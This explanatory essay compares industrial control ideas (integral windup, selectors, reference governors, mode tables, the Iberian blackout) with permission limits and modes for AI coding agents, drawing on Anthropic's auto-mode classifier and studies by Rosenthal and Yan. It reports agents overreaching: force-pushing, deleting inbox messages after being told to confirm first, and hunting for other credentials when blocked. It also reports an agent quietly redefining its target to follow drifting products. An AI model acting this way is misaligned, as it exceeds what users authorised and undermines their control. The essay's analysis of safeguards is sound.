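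Anthropic also tried a version that saw only the commands. It missed fewer dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A checker therefore needs the user's words to judge whether an action is authorised, even though those words may be ambiguous. On a test set of 52 real overeager actions, the full system let through 17 per cent, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not mention a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the 17 per cent figure does not show how often agents overreach.

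The user in the first case could have written, "Delete the branches on my machine that I have already merged, and list the ones on the server without changing them." This specifies the objects, the condition they must meet and what to leave alone. The restriction on changing the server's branches is only an instructed limit, but the agent no longer has to guess what "old" means or which branches the user meant.

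### When an agent sets the targets

An agent can also misread its goal when it is the slow layer. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a single-author preprint from July, puts a language model above the ordinary controllers of a simulated distillation column. The column should deliver a top product containing 99 per cent of the lighter component and a bottom product containing 1 per cent of it. Every five minutes, the agent reads the state of the column and proposes a setpoint for each product. A predictive controller then carries out these setpoints, using a linear model of the column to plan its moves.

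Rosenthal compares this arrangement with the same predictive controller working without an agent. The score is the gap between the products and their specifications, added up over time, so lower is better. The runs covered 16 operating points away from the column's normal one, and the agent's model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Task | Predictive controller alone | With the agent sending setpoints |
|---|---|---|
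| Reach the specification from a distant start | 162.08 | 58.55 |
| Hold the specification when the feed changes | 0.38 | 3.90 |

The figures are 95th percentiles, meaning that 5 per cent of results were worse. The agent reduced the error by a factor of 2.8 in the first task and increased it tenfold in the second. Rosenthal attributes the gain to the agent's ability to choose new targets when the controller's linear model becomes inaccurate, far from the normal operating point. But about 416 of the 800 runs with DeepSeek on this task collapsed, and the comparison did not include a predictive controller with a nonlinear model, which might have closed the gap. A second language model, Nemotron-3-Super, also did worse than the predictive controller at holding the specification, by a factor of 1.7 to 2. On the first task, 767 of its 800 runs collapsed.

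Part of the agent's trouble came from the wording of its goal. The prompt told it to "minimize IAE", the integral of the absolute error, but did not specify which error. Rosenthal meant the gap between the products and the fixed specification, but the agent could also read it as the gap between the products and the current setpoint, which it was free to move. At one operating point with a heavy feed, a further 20 per cent rise in the feed pushed the column off its specification, and in 6 of 10 runs the agent moved the setpoint to follow the products. In 5 of 10 runs at another point, it lowered the purity target step by step as the purity fell, until the column collapsed.

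Rosenthal then added one clarifying instruction to the prompt and repeated the runs. The behaviour disappeared at both points, in all 20 runs, and the median error at the first point fell from 6.40 to 0.126. This supports the view that the agent could do the task but had misunderstood the goal. However, Rosenthal tested the new prompt only on DeepSeek, not on Nemotron, where the behaviour had first appeared.

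Rosenthal also tested a checking gate with the original prompt. Before a proposal takes effect, the gate runs a copy of the simulated column 30 minutes ahead under the proposed setpoints and checks nine constraints on purity, liquid levels, flows and equipment. If the copy violates any of them, the gate sends the last accepted setpoint instead. At the first operating point, this reduced the median error from 6.40 to 0.486, still almost four times the error after the change of wording. The gate checked each proposal separately, and every early step of the drift passed because the column would have stayed within its limits for the next half hour. By the time a proposal failed, the last accepted setpoint had drifted too, so the gate kept the column from going much further off specification but could not bring it back.

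Most of the gate's interventions happened because the target was exactly at a limit. Of 1,839 proposals, the gate blocked 590, and 534 of these involved the upper limit of 99 per cent on the purity of the top product, which was also the specification. When the predictive controller corrected for a change in the feed, it typically settled between 0.004 and 0.06 percentage points above that limit. At one operating point with a low feed, the first proposal was the specification itself, and the gate rejected it. The gate had no earlier setpoint to fall back on, so all 50 runs ended immediately. The gate was useful elsewhere, since 318 of its blocks replaced an off-specification setpoint with the specification. Rosenthal suggests placing the target slightly inside the limit, by about as much as the controller overshoots, but the study did not test this.

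Rosenthal also tested whether a plant could do without the predictive controller by placing the agent directly above a set of simpler feedback controllers. All 50 runs finished, but in each of the four feed disturbances the column performed worse than when the same controllers kept their setpoints fixed. After the feed rose 20 per cent above its normal rate, the error was 1.020 with the agent and 0.331 with fixed setpoints. The specification was the same before and after each disturbance, so the agent would usually have done best to leave the setpoints alone.

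## Setting the limits

Rosenthal's gate could only accept a proposed setpoint or replace it with the last one it had accepted. Process engineers have finer ways to keep a process within its limits, and each addresses a problem that also arises when people set limits for AI agents.

### When the fast layer reaches a limit

When low pressure saturates the tank's feed valve, the flow stays at about 42 litres a minute, below the setpoint of 50, and the flow controller's integral action keeps adding up the error. Engineers call this growing sum integral windup. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) describes operation with the valve saturated as open-loop, because the measurement no longer affects the valve.

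The harm comes when the pressure recovers. Suppose the controller uses only integral action, which changes the requested opening by 0.1 percentage points a second for each litre a minute of error. With a shortfall of 8.3 litres a minute, the request rises from 100 to 200 per cent during two minutes of saturation. When the pressure returns, the open valve passes 83 litres a minute and the request falls by 3.3 points a second. The valve starts to close only when the request is back at 100, 30 seconds later, and by then the tank has taken in about 17 litres too many.

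A building's heating controller can wind up every night. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, give a representative schedule that holds rooms at about 21 °C from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and lets them cool to about 16 °C overnight. If the boiler shuts down at night but the controller stays on the daytime setpoint, the controller accumulates error for nine hours and the rooms overheat in the morning. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) treats windup as "a routine operating condition" in robot joints, which face large setpoint changes and sudden loads.

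The usual cure, back-calculation, feeds the integrator a second error, the gap between the output the controller requested and the output the valve could deliver. In the notation of *DiffLoop* (2021), the integral term *I* changes at each step as follows:

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ + kᵢ(rₜ − yₜ) + b(sat(vₜ) − vₜ)

Here *r* is the setpoint, *y* the measurement and *v* the requested output, while sat(*v*) is *v* cut off at the valve's limits. The last term is zero while the valve can follow the request, but once the request passes 100 per cent, it turns negative and reduces the integral. With *b* at 0.2 per second, the request in the example settles about 4 points above 100, and the valve starts to close about one second after the pressure returns.

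Windup can also spread to the layer above. As the level falls, the level controller's integral action raises the flow setpoint from 50 to 60 and then to 80, although the valve can't deliver any of these flows. When the pressure recovers, the flow controller follows the inflated setpoint. To prevent this, the engineer has to send the actual flow back to the level controller, so that it stops accumulating error when its commands have no effect.

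### One valve, several limits

A process often has more limits than valves. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, gives each limit its own simple controller and combines their outputs with selectors, which pass on the smallest or largest of their inputs. In one example, an operator sets the opening of a valve that admits gas and liquid from a well. If the operator opens it too far, the pressure in the well falls below 170 bar, which may damage the reservoir. A pressure controller therefore computes the opening that would hold 170 bar, and a MIN selector sends the valve either that opening or the operator's, whichever is smaller.

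If the operator asks for 60 per cent and the pressure controller computes 45, the valve goes to 45. When the well recovers and the controller's figure rises to 70, the valve goes to the operator's 60. The operator can therefore hold the valve below the controller's figure but not above it.

An active constraint is a limit that a plant should sit exactly on for the best economic result, and which constraint is active changes with conditions. Many academics, including Skogestad until about ten years ago, believed that following these changes required a model of the plant and an online optimiser. In many cases, selectors can do this from measurements, including returning the plant to normal operation after a disturbance.

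Limits can also conflict, and then the designer has to rank them. Skogestad's example is a cow barn with a fan that normally runs at 50 per cent. Carbon dioxide should stay below 1,000 parts per million (ppm), which requires a fast fan, but the temperature should stay above 5 °C, which requires a slow fan on a cold day. A MAX selector enforces a limit that needs a higher fan speed, and a MIN selector enforces one that needs a lower speed. The selectors work in sequence, and the last one overrides the others, so the most important limit goes last. In the barn, that limit is 3,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, above which the cows fall ill. The limit just before it is a minimum temperature of 0 °C, and the one before that is the ordinary limit of 1,000 ppm.

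| Outdoor temperature | Indoor temperature | Carbon dioxide | Fan | Heater | What the fan control holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 7.2 °C | 950 ppm | 50% | Off | The normal fan speed |
| −2.5 °C | 5.0 °C | 977 ppm | 47.6% | Off | 5 °C |
| −5 °C | 4.0 °C | 1,000 ppm | 45.6% | 25.7% | 1,000 ppm |
| −20 °C | 0.0 °C | 1,492 ppm | 24.4% | 100% | 0 °C |
| −40 °C | −6.4 °C | 3,000 ppm | 9.7% | 100% | 3,000 ppm |

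As the simulated weather gets colder, the less important limits give way in a fixed order, so nobody has to choose between them at the time. But priorities cannot make up for missing capacity. When it is warmer than about 18 °C outside, the barn exceeds its upper limit of 20 °C even with the fan at full speed, so Skogestad suggests spraying the cows with water.

A selector leaves most of its controllers idle, and idle controllers wind up. In mild weather, the controller for the 1,000 ppm limit measures 950 ppm and keeps lowering the fan speed it requests, with no effect. With Skogestad's settings and no protection, its request would fall by about 400 percentage points in eight hours. If more cows then raised the level to 1,100 ppm, the controller would need about four hours to bring its request back up to where it started. Every controller behind a selector therefore needs a form of back-calculation.

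Skogestad acknowledges that noisy measurements can make a selector switch rapidly back and forth, and that the theory of such switching is incomplete. The case for selectors rests largely on more than 60 years of industrial use. Selectors also tie each limit to a single valve or fan, so the limits can appear impossible to satisfy together even when a controller that moved all the valves and fans at once could satisfy them.

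### Moving the setpoint only as far as the limits allow

A selector changes what the valve receives, whereas a reference governor changes the setpoint before the controller receives it. Suppose the level in a ten-metre tank is at 5 metres and the operator asks for 9.5. The target is within the limit, but if the level overshoots by 16 per cent of each change, as it does when the two loops are equally fast, it would peak at 10.2 metres, so the tank will overflow.

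Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control*, give the classical update rule:

gₖ = gₖ₋₁ + κₖ(rₖ − gₖ₋₁)

Here *r* is the requested setpoint, *g* is the setpoint the governor applies, and κ lies between 0 and 1. At each step, the governor uses a model to predict how the process would respond if the new setpoint stayed constant, and picks the largest κ that keeps the predicted response within every limit. In the tank, κ is about 0.96 and the applied setpoint is 9.31 metres, so the level peaks at exactly 10 metres. Once the level has settled, the governor can raise the setpoint by the remaining 19 centimetres.

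At κ = 1 the governor does not interfere. At κ = 0 it briefly isolates the process from further setpoint changes, according to *Integrated Adaptive Control and Reference Governors for Constrained Systems with State-Dependent Uncertainties* (2022). Holding the old setpoint is a dependable fallback because that setpoint has already passed the same test.

The fallback depends on the model staying the same. Oveissi and Goel study a controller that learns its model while running, so a setpoint that looked safe under the old model may break a limit under the updated one. The safe choice may then be lower than both the old setpoint and the requested one, but the classical rule only considers values between them. They let the governor search a wider range and, if no setpoint satisfies every limit, choose the one with the smallest predicted violation, with a slight preference for the requested value.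 This governor enforced the limits in their simulations, but they do not prove that it always will.

Rosenthal's gate had the same weakness, since its fallback could have drifted. The gate blocked a purity target set exactly at the limit, whereas a governor could probably have applied a target slightly below it. Goals stated in words rarely allow this compromise. An agent can't go 96 per cent of the way towards "cancel my job", so a check on its actions usually has to allow the action, refuse it or ask.

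### Leaving room for error

A changing feed or drain also makes the level stray from its setpoint. If the error in the ten-metre tank can reach 0.4 metres, the planner has to treat 9.6 metres as the top. Engineers call this constraint tightening. In *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems*, Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues (2025) compute a bound on how far the actual position can be from the planned one, then shrink the planner's permitted region by that amount on every side.

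In their example, a simulated robot moves through a maze whose narrowest corridor is 0.75 units wide. When the fast layer corrects the robot's course twice a second, the error stays within 0.23, which leaves the planner at least 0.29 units of corridor to plan in. When it corrects only once a second, the error can reach 0.83, which leaves the planner no permitted region.

A faster inner loop therefore allows looser limits for the layer above. Restricting the planner to gentler accelerations has a similar effect, because the error bound in this example is proportional to the largest acceleration the planner may command. However, the guarantee for the robot's position holds only at the moments when the planner acts, once a second, and it assumes an exact linear model without disturbances.

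Garg, Cosner and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-rate Control Design under Input Constraints via Fixed-Time Barrier Functions*, keep the system within its limits between commands by also limiting how far the planner may move the setpoint. Suppose the fast layer can bring the tank's level from within 0.4 metres of its setpoint to within 0.1 before the next command arrives. If the planner then moves the setpoint by at most 0.3 metres, the level is within 0.4 metres of the new setpoint, and the same reasoning applies until the following command. With setpoints no higher than 9.5 metres, the level is at most 9.6 metres when each command arrives and at most 9.9 in between.

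The proof assumes that the fast layer always has enough force left to correct the error, which is not true when a valve is saturated. In simulation, the fast controller designed this way met the constraints, but a common alternative did not.

Rosenthal applies the same idea in suggesting that the purity target be set slightly inside its limit. A user who can spend at most 100 dollars on an AI agent might likewise set the cap at 80, in case charges for work already under way arrive after the agent has stopped.

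### Limits on each action and on the total

The valve's end stops limit the flow at each moment, while the switch high on the tank wall limits how much accumulates in the tank. An agent's spending needs both kinds of limit. If each purchase is checked separately, a cap of 50 dollars per purchase allows 100 purchases totaling 5,000 dollars. A cumulative cap requires something outside the agent to keep a running total and reject any purchase that would exceed the cap.

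Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than 460 million dollars on 1 August 2012 after a cumulative check stopped working. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, described the failure in its October 2013 order against the firm. Knight's automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. A technician installing new software missed one of eight servers. That server still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a signal meant for the new software switched the old code on.

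The old code originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was full. Knight moved the count to another part of the program in 2005 and did not retest the old code, which now kept sending orders after the customer's order was full. While processing 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares. The average trade was only about 100 shares, so a cap on the size of each order would have stopped few of them.

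Knight had a 2 million dollar limit on the total position in the account that collected the unexplained shares, but it had not connected this limit to the system that sent the orders. The firm ended up with unwanted positions of about 6.65 billion dollars. At the average rate at which these built up, it would have passed the limit in less than a second. Staff trying to fix the fault removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse.

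The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, already required brokers with market access to have both kinds of limit. Their systems must reject orders that would take the customer or the broker past a preset total credit or capital threshold, and orders that look wrong in price or size or appear to be duplicates. The broker itself must control these checks. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule, and the firm paid a $12 million penalty.

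### Enforced and instructed limits on AI agents

Knight's 2 million dollar limit was set in a system that nobody had connected to the router, so it wasn't enforced. An instruction in an agent's prompt can be just as weak. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) opens with a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to.

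An instructed limit can still express distinctions that are hard to put into software, such as "don't promise the customer a refund". But the agent may have to weigh it against the goal. The barn's designer ranked the limits beforehand, while a user who gives an agent several instructions rarely says which should take priority.

Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have enforced limits. According to Yan, Claude Code's standing rules can cover particular tools, commands, file paths and web domains, and both products can run an agent in a sandbox. A sandbox can't distinguish wanted from unwanted uses of a permitted file or connection, because it doesn't assess what an action means.

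An agent blocked by an enforced limit may also look for a way around it, as one in Anthropic's incident log did when it searched for other credentials. Like a controller in windup, that agent kept pushing towards a goal it could not reach. A user can instruct an agent to stop and report whenever a limit blocks the task, but the limit has to hold even if the agent ignores that instruction.

People without a technical background need to write rules in plainer categories than commands and file paths. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and lets users write rules about consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. When several rules apply, the strictest takes priority, much as a MIN selector passes on the smallest opening.

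A language model reads each tool's description and labels the tool with the consequences it can have. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the model's instructions, the main label agreed with human judgement 90 per cent of the time, and the full set of labels 69 per cent. Yan then simulated "never" rules on all 120 labelled tools. The rules failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools they should have blocked, and sending doubtful cases to the user reduced this only to 11 per cent. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The switch on the tank wall does not have this weakness, because it measures the level directly.

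### What people do with allow, ask and never

Yan also tested whether people protect themselves better when they write the rules. In August 2026, 113 US residents who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant took 18 scripted actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

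One group approved or denied every action. A second group used automated review, in which a model had already allowed 8 actions and left the participant to decide the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

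| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but this difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed most of the required actions. The rules produced fewer prompts than approval of every action, but did not reliably save time.

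Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, leaving those decisions for later, and chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133 of them.

The weak protection therefore came mainly from how participants answered the prompts. If people with standing rules had approved the returned actions at the same 40.3 per cent rate as the group that reviewed everything, they would have blocked about 61 per cent of the overreach, slightly more than that group did. Prompt fatigue does not readily explain the difference, since people with standing rules saw fewer prompts. Selection may explain some of it, because anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts from it, which left the more permissive participants to answer. People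 may also have felt that writing rules had already dealt with the danger. Yan's data cannot separate these explanations.

Participants preferred "ask" partly because the categories were coarse. Spending, sending and deleting each included some actions that the tasks required, so "never" would have blocked useful work and "allow" would have let overreach through. Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so "never" would not have blocked any useful work there. Still, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category and only 10 chose "never". They could not know in advance what the assistant would try to read.

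Participants reported high control in all three groups, including the one that blocked least. Their impressions did not reflect the difference in blocking, so such reports are weak evidence that settings give people real control.

The experiment has several weaknesses. It had a single author, the assistant followed a script, and mistakes had no consequences for participants. Overreach meant anything outside a task the researcher had invented, so approving it did not necessarily go against the participant's wishes. In the group asked to approve each action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for. Yan also extended recruitment for the standing-rules group alone, which weakens the random assignment. Among the 94 people in the initial randomised sample, the gap between the standing-rules and per-action approval groups was slightly larger,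 at 25.0 points, but only 16 of them had written rules. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the result does not show that writing rules made people less careful.

People who use agents professionally also vary in how closely they read permission prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Just under half said they read permission requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a figure Salerno and colleagues think is probably too low because it is self-reported. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

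Practitioners distinguish between kinds of access. Almost all were more willing to let an agent read than to grant other permissions, and 82 per cent were more willing to grant a permission when the agent ran in an isolated environment. However, 62 per cent would never grant access to sensitive data, 56 per cent would never grant administrator rights, and 23 per cent would never allow deletion. The sample came partly from the researchers' own contacts and social media, so these percentages may not hold for the whole profession.

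Some interviewees already combine the two approaches by approving most things in advance but keeping certain tools, commands, credentials or sensitive code off-limits. This puts firm limits where a mistake would be hardest to undo and leaves the agent free elsewhere. A firm limit can still be too broad. In Yan's simulated day, a ban on all deletion would have blocked one of the required actions.

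Yan proposes that software should look for patterns in a user's answers and suggest narrower rules for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may only reflect fatigue. In Yan's experiment, 23 people were asked under their own rules whether to allow a request to read private messages, and 17 approved it. Software that learned from their answers might well have suggested a rule to allow it.

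## Choosing the mode

Yan's participants answered one question for each category of action before the simulated day began. A user who chooses a mode answers all such questions at once, including some they may never have thought of. The switch on the tank's flow controller has three positions, so an operator's choice conveys about 1.6 bits of information. Yet it changes the controller's objective, whether the controller uses the flowmeter and where its setpoint comes from.

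A mode switch can change a controller's behavior with very little information because it only selects among behaviors that the designer has already defined and the operator has already learned. If the operator misremembers what a position does, or thinks the switch is in another position, the controller will accurately carry out a command the operator did not intend.

### Writing a mode table

A useful table states, for each mode, what the fast layer controls, what the numbers on the panel mean, what ends the mode and what follows it. The flow controller's table could look like this:

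| Mode | What the controller holds | What "50" on the panel means | What ends the mode | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing; the valve stays where the operator leaves it | Valve 50 per cent open | The operator selects another mode | Automatic, starting from the present flow |
| Automatic | The flow | 50 litres a minute | The operator switches, or the flowmeter fails | Manual, with the valve where it was |
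| Remote setpoint | The flow | Nothing; the level controller supplies the setpoint | The operator switches, or the level controller's signal stops | Automatic, at the last setpoint received |

At the usual pressure, a half-open valve passes about 42 litres a minute. An operator who enters 50 in manual, thinking the controller is in automatic, gets about eight litres a minute less than intended, and the level falls by almost a centimetre a minute.

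The last two columns matter because a mode can end without anyone choosing to end it. When the flowmeter fails, the controller can no longer hold a flow, so the designer has to decide beforehand whether the valve will stay put, close or open. The choice depends on whether an overflowing tank would be worse than an empty one.

Switching a controller from manual to automatic can also make the valve jump. Suppose the controller's output is the sum of a term proportional to the error and an integral term. The operator has been holding the valve 60 per cent open by hand, and the integral term is still at 20 per cent from an earlier run. If the flow is exactly on its setpoint when the operator selects automatic, the proportional term is zero, so the output is 20 per cent and the valve swings from 60 per cent open to 20. To prevent this, engineers use a method called bumpless transfer. While the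 controller is in manual, it keeps resetting its integral term to the valve position minus the proportional term, so that its output matches the valve position at the moment of the switch.

### One number with two meanings

A person can know what every mode does and still act as if the system were in a different one. *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (Aviation Today, 2005) gives the example of someone who presses the power button on a universal remote to start the DVD player but turns off the television, because the remote was in TV mode. According to *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes.

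Much of the research on mode error comes from aviation. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how airline pilots used the flight management system, the computer that crews program to fly the aircraft along a route. They examined pilots' experience in service, then ran a simulated flight experiment with events designed to test whether pilots understood the system and knew what it was doing. The pilots could operate it in ordinary conditions, but unusual situations that left little time revealed gaps in their understanding.

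Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, describe how flexibility adds to the pilot's work. Each extra mode gives the pilot another way to do a task, but the pilot then has to know when to use it, remember how it behaves and keep track of whether it is active. Woods also observes in the NASA report that clumsy technology tends to add work when people are already busiest.

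Air Inter flight 148 had such a moment on 20 January 1992, as its Airbus A320 approached Strasbourg. The autopilot could descend at a chosen angle or at a chosen vertical speed. One button switched between the two modes, which shared a knob and a display window. A descent angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as −3.3, and a descent of 3,300 feet a minute appeared as −33. At a ground speed of 150 knots, the first is a descent of about 880 feet a minute, and the second is a slope of about 12 degrees.

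According to the French commission of inquiry, the aircraft began its final descent at the right place but at about 3,300 feet a minute instead of about 800. At the start of the descent, the crew was also lining up with the runway and preparing the aircraft for landing. They did not correct the descent rate, and the aircraft, which had no ground proximity warning system, hit high ground near Mont Sainte-Odile, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

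The commission could not establish with certainty why the descent was so steep. It thought the crew had probably confused the two modes or entered the wrong value, and considered a fault in the control panel highly unlikely. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed with four digits. A pilot who sees −3300 can't mistake it for an angle, even without knowing which mode is active.

### A mode that left the speed to nobody

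In other cases the person's copy of the table is wrong. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, was too high on its approach to San Francisco. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change. In this mode, the autopilot holds the airspeed by raising or lowering the nose, and the engines supply the power to reach a selected altitude. The crew had set 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing. Because the aircraft was already below 3,000 feet, it began to climb.

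The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle, which adjusts the engines, then entered a mode called "hold", in which it leaves the levers where they are. The pilot was now controlling the nose by hand, and nothing was controlling the speed, which fell from a target of 137 knots to about 103. The crew tried to abandon the landing only when the aircraft was less than 100 feet up, and it struck the seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

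The pilot had expected the autothrottle to keep the speed from falling too low, and in most modes it would have. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listed the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control among the probable causes, along with poor management of the descent, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to go around. It also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described the automation inadequately, which made a mode error more likely.

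The cockpit display did show the word "hold", which someone without the table could easily take to mean that the autothrottle was holding the speed. The table's second column would have ruled this out, since its entry for this mode would read "the position of the thrust levers". The NTSB's findings also emphasize monitoring, because a crew that had watched the airspeed could have recovered without understanding the mode.

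### When the rules prescribe the wrong mode

On 28 April 2025, many generators on the Spanish power grid were running in the mode that the rules prescribed, but that mode did nothing to counter the voltage rise that blacked out Spain and Portugal.

In an alternating-current grid, some power flows back and forth without doing useful work. Engineers call it reactive power and measure it in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A generator in voltage control mode measures the voltage and absorbs more reactive power when the voltage is too high. A generator in fixed power factor mode keeps its reactive power in a constant ratio to the useful power it produces, regardless of the voltage.

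At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a solar plant producing 100 megawatts (MW) absorbs about 20 MVAr. If its output falls to 50 MW, it absorbs only about 10 MVAr, so the voltage rises. A plant in voltage control mode could respond by absorbing more, up to the capacity of its equipment. The plant in fixed power factor mode holds its ratio while the voltage rises, much as the tank's flow controller holds its flow while the level drifts.

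*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) reconstructs the last minute before the blackout from the official investigation. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants in fixed power factor mode reduced their output by about 500 MW. At a power factor of 0.98, this would have removed about 100 MVAr of absorption from a grid whose voltage was already rising. Just after 12:32:57, protection equipment near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation that had been absorbing another 165 MVAr. The voltage rose further, and more plants disconnected. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the investigators, 727 MW near Badajoz disconnected at 12:33:16 and 928 MW in several provinces a second later. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco.

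ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including fixed power factor operation. Conventional generators gave less voltage support than they should have. Operators had to connect shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand, and only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid to reach 435 kV, which left hardly any margin before generators disconnected. Half an hour earlier, operators had damped two episodes of oscillation with measures that raised the voltage as a side effect.

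ENTSO-E's published account does not quantify how much each factor contributed, so it does not show that voltage control mode alone would have prevented the blackout. But the mode the plants were using did contribute, because it turned a fall in output into a rise in voltage and kept the plants from responding to that rise.

Albustami and Taha's simulations show how much the second effect can matter. They took the most dangerous event they found for each of several test grids and counted how many other plants disconnected within a second. When they put the plants in a mode that responds to voltage, the number fell from 11 to 2 in one grid, from 4 to 0 in another and from 17 to 1 in a third. A fourth grid had no disconnections in either mode. The grids were standard models, not models of the Spanish grid.

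EPRI, a US research institute, found in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) that Spanish rules had renewable generators operate in power factor control. Iberdrola and Endesa, two electricity companies with plants in Spain, paid for the review. An earlier EPRI presentation (2025) noted that Spain had required voltage control capability for many years "but not used" it. Industry associations quoted in pv Europe's *Insufficient voltage control decisive Iberian blackout* went further, saying that the law at the time did not allow renewables to take part in voltage control. Spain revised the procedure on 12 June 2025. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the investigators now recommend that generators use voltage control wherever possible.

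Operators could not have changed the mode in time during the emergency. Albustami and Taha cite the investigators' finding that manual voltage control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, and that only equipment responding automatically could have limited the voltage rise. The mode has to suit an emergency before one begins, because there may be no time to send a command once a person has recognised it.

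The direct-current link between Spain and France illustrates the opposite problem, a mode that outlasts its purpose. According to Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, switching the link to "fixed power" mode has been a very effective way to damp oscillations for years. On the day of the blackout, the link kept delivering its fixed power after the alternating-current lines had disconnected, and it did not drop out until 12:33:24. The investigators' simplified diagram of causes does not include this mode, so it may have made little difference. Still, an entry under "what ends the mode" would have prompted someone to ask what the link should do if the oscillations stopped and a different fault began.

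### The modes of a coding agent

Claude Code's permission modes also determine what the agent may do, who checks it and what happens when a check fails. The main ones are these:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | Who or what checks the rest | What ends the mode | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files, and anything a standing rule allows | The user, one action at a time | The user switches | The mode selected |
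| Plan | Reading and searching, with no changes to files | The user, who reviews the whole plan | The user approves the plan | The agent carries it out in another mode |
| Auto | Reading, edits inside the project, and other actions that a classifier passes | The classifier | The user switches, or the classifier blocks 3 actions in a row or 20 in a session | The mode selected, or manual approval |
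| Bypass | Everything that no rule denies | Nobody | The user switches | The mode selected |

The same request can therefore have different results in different modes. If a user types "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete branches from the shared server, the user gets a permission prompt in manual mode. Auto mode should block the command, and bypass mode deletes the branches unless a standing rule forbids it. In the command-line version, users move through the modes by pressing Shift+Tab. One press too many changes the meaning of the next request, just as the button on the A320's panel changes the meaning of the next entry.

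The effect of a standing rule can also depend on the mode. Many users of manual mode write a rule that allows all Python commands, so that they aren't prompted for each one. Since a Python program can do almost anything on a computer, this rule permits almost any action. In auto mode, it would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier, so the software suspends it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that these rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. Someone who switches from auto to manual mode to be more careful may therefore get less checking of Python commands.

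Some limits apply only in one mode. Anthropic's auto mode classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do it has to run the command personally or leave auto mode, which also removes the classifier's other checks. Allowing the single action and then returning to auto mode would be safer.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, describes auto mode as a middle path between manual approval and bypassing approval. A model that Anthropic calls a classifier checks the agent's riskier actions and makes the decisions that a user would otherwise make at the prompts.

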